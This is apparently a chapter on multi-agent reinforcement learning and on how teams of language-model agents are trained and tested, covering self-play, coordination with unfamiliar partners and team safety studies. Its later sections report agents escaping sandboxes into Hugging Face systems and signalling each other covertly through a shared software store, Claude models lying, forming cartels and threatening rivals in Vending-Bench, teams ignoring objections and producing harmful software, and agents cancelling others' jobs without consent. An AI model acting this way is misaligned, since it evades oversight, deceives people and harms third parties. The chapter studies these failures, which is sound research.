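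Measures of teamwork can also be gamed. A common measure of speedup divides the number of steps a job would take if they were done one at a time by the number on its slowest path. Suppose an orchestrator spends one step creating a subagent that works for 20. The speedup is $21/21 = 1$. If it creates three more subagents to do the same work, the speedup is $81/21 \approx 3.9$, although the job is no faster and uses almost four times as many steps. Wu and colleagues therefore report speedup but do not reward it. They also divide the subagents' credit by the number of subagents that receive any, so that creating more of them does not automatically produce larger updates.

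A penalty for each token or tool call would directly discourage needless subagents, but too large a penalty could bring back serial collapse. Developers would have to find a suitable penalty by experiment, and it would probably differ between tasks.

### Decisions without a clear training signal

In a survey of 84 works up to May 4, 2026, Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to give a task, how agents should communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method aimed explicitly at stopping, though some agents learn when to stop indirectly. In Feng and colleagues' maths team, the verifier ends the task by accepting a solution, and the team's result affects the verifier's training. But the reward for a wrong answer is the same whether the verifier stopped too early or the solver would never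 have found the solution.

Individual messages also get hardly any training signal. Only one work in Zhang's survey estimates what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message. The orchestrator gets credit for combining results through the final answer, yet Gao and colleagues found combining to be the weakest of the three orchestration skills they scored, behind dividing up tasks and assigning them. It is impossible to tell from a wrong final answer alone whether the subagents' reports were bad or the orchestrator misused good ones.

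Rerunning a task with one decision changed would separate these cases, but with large teams that takes a lot of compute. According to Kimi, a K2.5 team can make up to 1,500 tool calls on one task. If the team has its full 100 subagents, removing each in turn would take 100 extra runs, and GRPO already repeats every task several times. Most of the academic methods Zhang surveyed were tested on tasks of only 10 to 100 steps. Zhang also found no method for training a team to stay easy for a person to redirect partway through a task.

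## Choosing the partners and opponents agents train with

Training rewards an agent for whatever works with the agents it trains with, including habits that work with nobody else. Suppose a developer trains the two doorway robots together until A always goes first and B always waits. Nothing about the doorway favours that order, so a second training run may end with B going first. Each pair gets through the door every time. But if A from the first run meets B from the second, both go and they jam, and if B from the first run meets A from the second, both wait.

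A convention is a rule that works only because the partner follows it too. Agents need conventions to coordinate, but a convention that two agents have developed between themselves is useless with a partner that hasn't learned it. The developer can influence which conventions an agent learns by choosing its training partners.

### Mixing agents from separate runs

In cross-play, a developer pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose robot A goes first in runs 1 and 3, and robot B goes first in run 2. The table gives the two robots' combined reward, which is 5 when both get through and 0 otherwise.

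| | B from run 1 | B from run 2 | B from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A from run 1** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **A from run 2** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **A from run 3** | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The diagonal cells, where each robot has its own training partner, show three perfect teams. The problem is visible only in the other cells. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of it called joint-policy correlation. If $\bar D$ is the average of the diagonal cells and $\bar O$ the average of the rest, the proportional loss is

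$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

Here $\bar D = 5$ and $\bar O = 10/6 \approx 1.67$, so a robot paired with one it didn't train with earns 67% less reward on average.

Lanctot and colleagues measured this loss for pairs of independent learners whose training runs differed only in the random seed. In laser tag, where players score by hitting each other with a light beam, the loss was 34.2% on a small map and 71.7% on a larger one where the players saw less of the board. It was only 0.3% in a game of collecting apples and 2.2% in one where both players had to reach a destination, probably because neither game required players to react much to each other. Laser tag is a contest, so the lower totals mean fewer hits rather than worse cooperation, because the players had learned to hunt one particular opponent.

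### Self-play

Self-play trains an agent against or alongside copies of itself. One network can control every player and learn from all their experience, and the developer needs no human data or hand-written opponents. The copies improve with the agent, so the task keeps getting harder. *TerraZero* (2026), which applies self-play to driving, calls this an automatic curriculum. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents developed their tactics in a similar way, as each side's new tactic gave the other a new problem to solve.

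Self-play has succeeded most in two-player games with exactly opposed interests, such as chess and Go. In these games, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain average result against every opponent, so it does not matter which equilibrium training finds. Real training only approximates an equilibrium, however, and researchers have trained adversaries that beat strong Go programs. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, since each robot in the table above plays its part in some equilibrium, yet a mixed pair can earn nothing. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that driving is probably one of the harder games, because drivers' interests are neither identical nor opposed.

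Researchers had documented the problem with unfamiliar partners well before 2025, often in Hanabi, where players rely on each other's hints to learn what cards they hold. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention in which the hint "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of the game. Players in different runs learned opposite meanings for the same signal, and those with different conventions failed when they played together.

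Human partners are also unfamiliar to these agents. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested agents in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but far worse when paired with a simulated human.

### Playing against past versions

An agent that plays only its latest copy can forget how to beat older ones. In rock-paper-scissors, if the latest copy always plays paper, the agent learns to play scissors and gets no practice at beating scissors. Developers can address this by saving copies during training and drawing some opponents from them. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, played about 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions.

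Keeping earlier opponents to train against takes storage, and the agent may spend time on opponents it already beats easily. The benefit depends on what the developer wants from the agent. Lanctot and colleagues used a small poker game to compare their own method with Neural Fictitious Self-Play, which trains an agent to respond to the average of past play. The Neural Fictitious Self-Play agent was harder to exploit, but it won less from weak opponents because it had not learned to take advantage of their mistakes.

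Training agents with past versions of their partners does little to stop them from relying on private conventions. If agent A has gone first since early in training, nearly all saved copies of agent B wait for A.

### Response oracles

Drawing past versions at random treats a useless old policy and a dangerous one alike. Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which choose the mixture of opponents by analysing how the stored policies perform against each other. The method repeats four steps:

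1. Play every combination of stored policies and record the average rewards in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game, and calculate how often each player should use each of its policies.
3. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the store.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the store contains only "always rock". The best response is "always paper", which is added to the store. A player choosing between those two should always pick paper, so the next response added is "always scissors". With all three in the store, the solution is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can improve on it.

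The developer can choose how to calculate the mixture in step 2. If all the weight goes on the newest policy, the agent trains only against that policy. Equal weights give fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues gave every stored policy some weight, because an agent that trains only against an equilibrium never learns to respond to opponents who play differently.

Step 3 takes a lot of compute because it is a full training run, much of which may go to relearning basic skills. The table also grows quickly. With ten policies per player, it has 1,000 cells for three players and a million for six. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built an approximate version that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel and doesn't need the full table.

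With ten levels, this version cut the loss from playing with strangers from 34.2% to 5.5% on the small laser-tag map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the larger one. On the larger map, the average score with a stranger rose from 5.7 to 15.9, while the score with the original partner fell only from 20.2 to 18.7. Five levels did almost as well as ten. But in the two games where playing with strangers had done little harm, the method lowered scores, from about 147 to 140 for collecting apples and from 109 to 90 for reaching a destination.

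These results are from 2017. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is part of a continuing effort to make the method more efficient. The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues is a reason for caution, because the double-oracle approach behind PSRO was among the methods that did no better than PPO.

### AlphaStar's league

In 2019 DeepMind published AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II. StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in circles, and an agent can reach a high win rate while still losing to an unusual opening. DeepMind's answer was to train some agents only to find such weaknesses. Its league had three kinds of agent:

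- Main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to use. They trained against themselves, past versions of every agent in the league, and opponents that had given them trouble.
- Main exploiters trained against the current main agents. An exploiter could win with a trick that would fail against anyone else, and the main agents then had to learn to defend against it.
- League exploiters trained against past versions of the whole league, looking for strategies that none of its members could handle.

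Exploiters periodically went back to a starting policy that imitated human players, so that they would search for new weaknesses. The league also matched agents more often with the opponents they found harder to beat. One weighting rule gives an opponent that the agent beats with probability $x$ a weight of $(1-x)^p$. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time gets 0.01.

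AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official ladder. Training used twelve agents, each with 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, trained only to improve the other three.

League training has since been applied to robots. Researchers at the University of Zurich used it to train racing drones that overtook each other at more than 22 metres per second and beat a champion-level human pilot in multi-drone races. They had half as many collisions as the best drones trained alone, and the researchers credit the varied training opponents with making the drones safer around people. The comparison doesn't show how much a league adds to ordinary self-play, because the other drones trained alone.

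### Other-play

The methods so far were designed mainly for opponents. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) addresses private conventions between partners. It starts from the observation that many of them depend on labels with no significance for the task, such as which colour means "play the leftmost card". Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected reward $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Other-play instead maximises

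$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged.

Suppose two players must choose the same one of ten levers without talking. Matching on any of the first nine gives a reward of 1, and matching on the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-play shuffles the nine identical levers separately for each player during training. Both players can then recognise only the 0.9 lever, so they learn to choose it and get 0.9 even with a stranger trained the same way.

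One way to train agents for Hanabi is to randomly permute the colours one player sees, with a new permutation each game. The agents then can't use "blue" to mean "leftmost", because the partner may see blue as red. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained this way tend to hint at a card's number instead, and that the method once had the best score with unfamiliar partners. However, hinting by number is still a convention, and a partner that communicates through colours would not share it.

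Other-play adds little computation to self-play, but the developer must specify the game's symmetries. It also prevents agents from learning arbitrary rules that would be useful. For example, two identical robots at a doorway need a rule for which goes first, but other-play cannot give them one unless they can see a difference between them, such as which is closer.

### Fictitious co-play

Human partners are often clumsy as well as unfamiliar. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained agents to handle both problems with a method called fictitious co-play. They ran self-play several times from different random starts and saved copies of the agents throughout each run. Then they froze these copies and trained a new agent to work well with all of them. The different runs supply different conventions, and the early copies stand in for unskilled partners.

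This method requires many training runs to produce one agent. In the cooking game, that agent scored significantly higher than self-play agents when paired with new agents or with people. It also outscored agents that had trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

The collection contains only partners trained to maximise the game's reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient choice, so every partner in the collection makes onion soup. When a person decided to make tomato soup, the agent trained with these partners ruined it.

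Later methods therefore choose partners more deliberately. CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains each new partner to do well with itself and badly with the earlier partners, which pushes it towards a different convention. That aim alone would also reward an agent for recognising strangers and sabotaging them, so CoMeDi adds a training step to discourage this. It was the only method in the paper's user study to beat the average that people achieved with an expert human partner, though the result was only narrowly significant ($p = 0.045$). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model that generates new partners, which developers can adjust with a small amount of human data.

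### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that current language models often coordinate poorly with strangers, even though they are trained on a great deal of text about human conventions. In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair earns 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which carries no penalty, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which carries a penalty of 5. She can also end the game for a reward of 1.

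With an agreed code, using the light would earn 10. Without one, Bob's guess is right half the time, for an average of 0. Removing the wall earns a certain 5, so it is the best choice with a stranger. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless treated "on" as naturally meaning cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as naturally meaning dog, so the two failed when paired. Some agents that wrote their policies as code matched animals with signals by ordering each pair, with "cat" before "dog". They still disagreed, because some put "on" before "off" and matched "cat" with "on", while others read off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also changes with the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

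Models did not reliably share a convention even with copies of themselves. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from 75%, and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw. More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution that several larger ones missed, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

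Hayler and colleagues then gave both agents a short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, which applies the idea behind other-play without retraining. In the cat-and-dog game, the agents now consistently removed the wall. The instruction reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where the players had time to establish a convention during play, the instruction made them too cautious to try. Developers also have to agree on the instruction in advance, though a general principle is easier to agree on than a code for every task.

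### Learning to drive among 150 copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a driving study, is the largest published test of varied companions. Its simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on one map, and a single network with six million parameters controls them all. This is plain self-play, but the copies behave differently because each has its own size, handling and reward weights for aims such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. Some are cautious, many will run a red light, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each agent sees its own reward weights but not the others', so it cannot rely on them to behave as it would.

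Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The reported cost was less than $5 per million kilometres, which comes to under $8,000 in total. The policy beat the best earlier systems on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although it had not trained on any of them and most of the earlier systems specialized in one.

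| Benchmark | Collisions | Causes, according to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 15 in 1,118 scenarios | 9 from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, 4 from pedestrians who did not react, 2 from other drivers running lights |
| Waymax | 187 in 44,097 scenarios | 5 avoidable and the policy's fault; nearly all the rest from the simulated traffic or from starting in a collision |

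These results are good evidence that the policy can drive among unfamiliar vehicles, a skill self-play often fails to teach. However, the other vehicles were simpler than real drivers. In Waymax they followed the recorded paths of human drivers, but a formula controlled their speed. Scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax lasted only 8 to 14 seconds, and nuPlan's scoring ignored red lights. The policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of finding them in camera images, and it never drove a real car.

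The study's most striking figure, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, is weaker evidence. Every vehicle in that test ran the same policy, with its settings adjusted for safety, so the figure belongs on the diagonal of a cross-play table, where policies are paired with themselves. It is a poor guide to how often the policy would crash among people.

Beating other systems also does not show whether a system's advantage came from scale, varied companions or self-play itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car with training a car alongside up to ten copies of itself in the same simulator. Average performance was about the same, even though the self-play versions received twice as many training updates. The single car already trained in mixed traffic, so the copies may have added little variety.

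Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's general approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks were a tenth of the size and trained on at most 630 years of driving, so this was not an exact replication. Their best policy scored 30 out of 100 on CARLA's main set of routes, where Gigaflow's scored 93. One of their two policies hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's, but both of theirs broke many traffic rules. Some cars had learned to pass a red light by swerving into the oncoming lane, because the simulator penalized only cars that crossed the stop line in their own lane. Training alongside other cars had taught the policy to avoid them, but it could not correct a badly specified reward.

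Newer work tries to keep the scale of self-play while bringing the conventions closer to human ones. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce driving habits that are effective but incompatible with people. They used 30 minutes of human driving to guide training. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the resulting policies coordinated with recorded human drivers they had not seen before. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the policy for staying close to a model of human driving. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different physics and goals, whereas Gigaflow used one movement model for all of them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from camera images.

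### How companions shape dispositions

The partners and opponents an agent trains with also affect how it tends to treat others when it has no instructions about that. This matters more now that companies train language models in groups. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that developers would replace hand-written team prompts with group training, and a year later OpenAI confirmed that it trains agents to delegate work and communicate.

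William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes the likely side effects of training agents together in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). Agents that learn to follow an orchestrator's assignments may become too willing to adopt any other agent's goal. If training rewards each agent for its apparent contribution, agents may exaggerate their work or hide it so that others cannot take the credit. Competition may teach them to deceive and exploit their rivals. These are mostly predictions, but there is some evidence on cooperation and competition.

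The evidence on cooperation comes from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on separate tasks and had no permission to communicate, but they used a shared software store as a message board. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI writes that it believes such communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. It also found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent stopped because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Anderson goes further, reporting that OpenAI thinks subagent training was important in making agents defer to each other.

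That explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others. OpenAI found that severe cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, but many other things changed during that run. The company's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, describes a model trained for persistence as well as collaboration. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists impossible tasks, persistence and messages from peers as causes. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% had never been solved by any model, so agents may have turned to each other partly because they were stuck. Researchers could separate these causes by training the same model with and without multi-agent tasks, then giving both versions the same messages from peers.

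The evidence on competition comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market in which models run competing vending machines. Some Claude models lied, formed price cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and it disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

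Andon Labs, which runs the Vending-Bench test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less than earlier models. It found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen before. The change is encouraging, but Opus 4.8 may differ from its predecessors in other ways that affected its behaviour.

Opus 4.8 also earned much less money than earlier Claude models in the single-player version of the test. It may have lost income by dealing honestly, or it may have been worse at business without the training that Anthropic removed. Removing the business training and the training against adversarial agents separately would help show which.

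## Testing agents one at a time and what that misses

A component test runs one agent by itself through a set of situations and records what it does. Such tests are cheap to repeat, and when one fails there is only one agent to examine. The result is an average over the situations in the test. If $q(x)$ is the share of runs that present situation $x$, and $f(x)$ is the probability that the agent fails in it, the test estimates

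$$\sum_x q(x)\, f(x).$$

Suppose a delivery robot fails in 0.2% of runs when a doorway is clear and in 50% when another robot is close by. If another robot is close by in 1% of test runs, the measured failure rate is about 0.7%. In a building where another robot is close by in 40% of runs, the same robot fails in about 20% of all runs. It behaves as it did in the test, but it encounters other robots forty times as often.

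### Carrying the result over to the group

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and set out two conditions for applying evidence about a part to the whole. First, the part's behaviour in tests must reliably predict its behaviour once installed, which requires the inputs in use to resemble those in the test. Second, testers must know how the parts affect one another, so that they can work out the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts.

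Engineers can often meet both conditions with ordinary machinery, because a written specification fixes what passes between two parts. Language-model agents usually exchange text that one agent writes during the job and another interprets. An agent in a group therefore receives inputs that no tester chose. An agent with a memory also changes during the job, and a memory that several agents share can change all of them at once. Testing one copy of a model also does not show what happens when several copies make the same choice together.

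The second condition fails because many links form only while the group is running. Richard and colleagues give the example of a military planning system that assigns supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each subagent may return a valid plan, but the three plans may assume different timetables and positions for the same forces. Testing one subagent cannot reveal this fault, because it exists only once the orchestrator combines the plans. They also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output in 43% of attempts by combining two models, but in less than 3% with either model alone.

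Richard and colleagues inferred most of these weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, and ran no tests of their own. Measuring the size of the problem requires a controlled comparison in which one agent and a group do the same job using the same model.

### Less cautious teams

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client whose request invited misconduct, such as raising a bank's profits from borrowers who struggle to repay. The researchers based these requests on enforcement cases brought by US federal agencies. The agents in the group had roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received the list of roles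 and had to simulate the discussion before writing, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference.

In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coders built software. One program recommended news articles to readers, who viewed false stories more often, and the other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Language models graded the proposals for business value and ethics, using criteria adapted from the document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The researchers graded the software by running it. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's for Claude Opus 4.1, with each score on a scale from 0 to 1.

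| Task | Business score | Ethics or safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten scenarios) | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 |

Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests, and refusals earn very high ethics scores, but this explains only about a fifth of the consultancy gap. Removing every refusal reduced the gap from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale. Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. These raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the automatic grader gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from the grader rewarding cautious wording, although each proposal had only one rater and the raters were not ethicists.

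*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier study, examines the sepsis task more closely. The team had one project manager, which split the work into eight modules, and eight coders, which could not message one another. The agents had 400 patient records. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 people. That alone would cost $108,000, more than the total budget of $100,000.

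The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. The team scored about 59 percentage points below the single agent with Claude Mythos Preview, while the difference was about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model, so the first gap is far too large to be chance. A developer who had tested only single agents could not have told which model would make a much less safe team.

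### One agent for each person

The members of those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen studied agents that serve different people who need the same limited resource. They compared a single coordinator agent that received everyone's requests with a group in which each person had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. They plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

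In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers needed 288 million tokens but had a budget of 100 million. In the second setting, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a release deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to free a routine patient's slot, rebook that patient and tell them about the change. The table shows results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send messages.

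| Setting and measure | Coordinator, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Separate agents, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code release: share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic: both patients dealt with properly | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one person in the group had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

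With GPT-5.6 Terra, the gap between separate agents and a coordinator depended on how clinic patients gave the relevant facts. When each patient gave them all in one call, the separate agents succeeded in 89.6% of cases and the coordinator in 89.9%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the separate agents succeeded in 44.9% and the coordinator in 70.2%.

### Narrow subtasks and ignored objections

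When a manager divides a job, a requirement that applies to the whole job can be left out of the parts. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only made financial projections or searched the web usually did not. Shen and colleagues found this by reading transcripts, but the finished software shows a similar pattern. Of the 50 news recommenders built by single agents, 30 combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of the 50 built by teams relied on a language model alone.

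In one run, a team's documentation listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but its ranking code put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. False stories made up 88% of the team's 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. According to Shen and colleagues, different agents wrote the documentation and the code, and neither had seen the other's work. The same ranking would make sense for choosing articles to fact-check, so the agent that wrote the code may have misunderstood its purpose. The team may not have chosen to accept more misinformation in return for more views.

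Some agents objected, but often without effect. Consultancy agents that refused to take part stopped receiving emails, and the others finished the proposal without them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer, which had written a balanced ranking method, approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and did not mention that the two conflicted.

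### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to step in during an emergency when others who could help are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in teams of agents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of each sepsis run and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real patient data, seen it miss sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than a single agent did, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them.

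Averaged over five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points. By this estimate, those three behaviours account for about 84% of the gap.

That is good evidence for the sepsis task, but it does not prove causation. The researchers randomised the arrangement but not the agents' behaviour, so whatever led an agent to test the program may also have led it to write a better one. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

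The three behaviours explained much less of the gap for the news recommender, at 16%, and that share was not statistically significant. An agent noticed the harm in only about 7% of ordinary team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Most of the recommender gap must have another cause, plausibly the narrow subtasks described above.

### Inactive agents and unread messages

In the computing-budget setting, many agents never acted. As groups grew from four members to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, or from about 2.6 active agents per group to 1.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the number of active agents rose slightly, from about 3.3 to 4. The larger groups had different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason. Paliskara and colleagues also found that low scores in large groups were associated with late starts and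 especially with spending on jobs that never finished.

Timing was often the problem for the personal assistants. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed it. But in only 47% to 67% of those runs, depending on the model, had the agent received the message before it placed the order or booking. Agents that had received it in time honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that had not. Part of the timing problem came from the test software, which could deliver a message after the agent had already committed to an order.

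When Opus 5's agents missed the deadline for a patient whose facts were spread over several calls, the agent handling the case already had every fact 57% of the time. It typically offered the patient a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

### What repaired the groups

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the sepsis team, and the most reliable was a combination of two. The project manager wrote a document setting out safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. The table shows how many percentage points higher each arrangement scored than the ordinary team.

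| Model | One agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with both lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |

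The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested their programs more, and the three behaviours explain about three quarters of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. This suggests that the document mainly made each coder more cautious. On the news recommender, using both brought most models to within a few points of the single agent, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

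A group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview and none of it for Opus 4.6, so a developer could not rely on it to do so. In the clinic, messaging sometimes made results worse. Opus 5's agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they could not message one another and in 69.5% when they could, though they shared patient notes and a calendar in both versions.

Reviews by separate agents, the other coders or the manager did not close the sepsis gap either, even when the reviewers were told to check for safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either. Giving that duty to only one coder usually did, as one would expect if responsibility had been divided among too many agents.

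A leader also helped the agents that shared a computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Claude groups with four or eight users then did better than the coordinator, but groups with sixteen did not. In the code-release setting, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the release manager's order of priority.

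Allowing only a leader to place the order made almost no difference for the personal assistants. When the researchers reran group bookings that had failed, 45.5% of Opus 5's reruns succeeded with no change and 47.4% succeeded with a leader. Without the unchanged reruns for comparison, the leader would have seemed to fix nearly half the failures. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

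### Conflicts built into the tasks

Both studies of cooperative teams used tasks in which safety conflicts with money or views, so a lower safety score could reflect a defensible decision to take the budget seriously. The results also don't show how often teams cause harm in ordinary work, where the goals may not conflict.

The sepsis results suggest that the teams differed in more than how they weighed money against safety. Treating a patient costs $3,500 more than discharging one, so an average cost of $1,000 leaves room to treat 14 of the 100 test patients. A perfect program could therefore catch 14 of the 28 sepsis cases, or 50%, within that budget. The Mythos Preview team gained 84.2 points from the lead and the document, and no score can exceed 100%, so the ordinary team must have averaged less than 16%. Real programs are far from perfect, but a score that low suggests that many of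 the team's programs were bad at finding sepsis. This fits the evidence that teams ran them on real data less often.

A single agent's performance is also only one possible standard. By the same arithmetic, a single Mythos Preview agent caught at most about 75% of cases on average, short of the 95% target. With Sonnet 4.6, the single agent scored 18 points below the team that had both a lead and a document, so matching the single agent would have been a poor goal. A very high safety score is not necessarily ideal, because a program that treats everybody catches every case. Comparing the group with one agent shows whether a component test predicts the group's behaviour, but the developer must separately set the requirements for acceptable behaviour.

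A coordinator is also a demanding standard because it sees every request at once, and people who work for different organisations, or who want to keep their plans private, may be unable to share one. A total score can also hide how individuals fare. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, but the people whose jobs were affected would probably not consider that good coordination.

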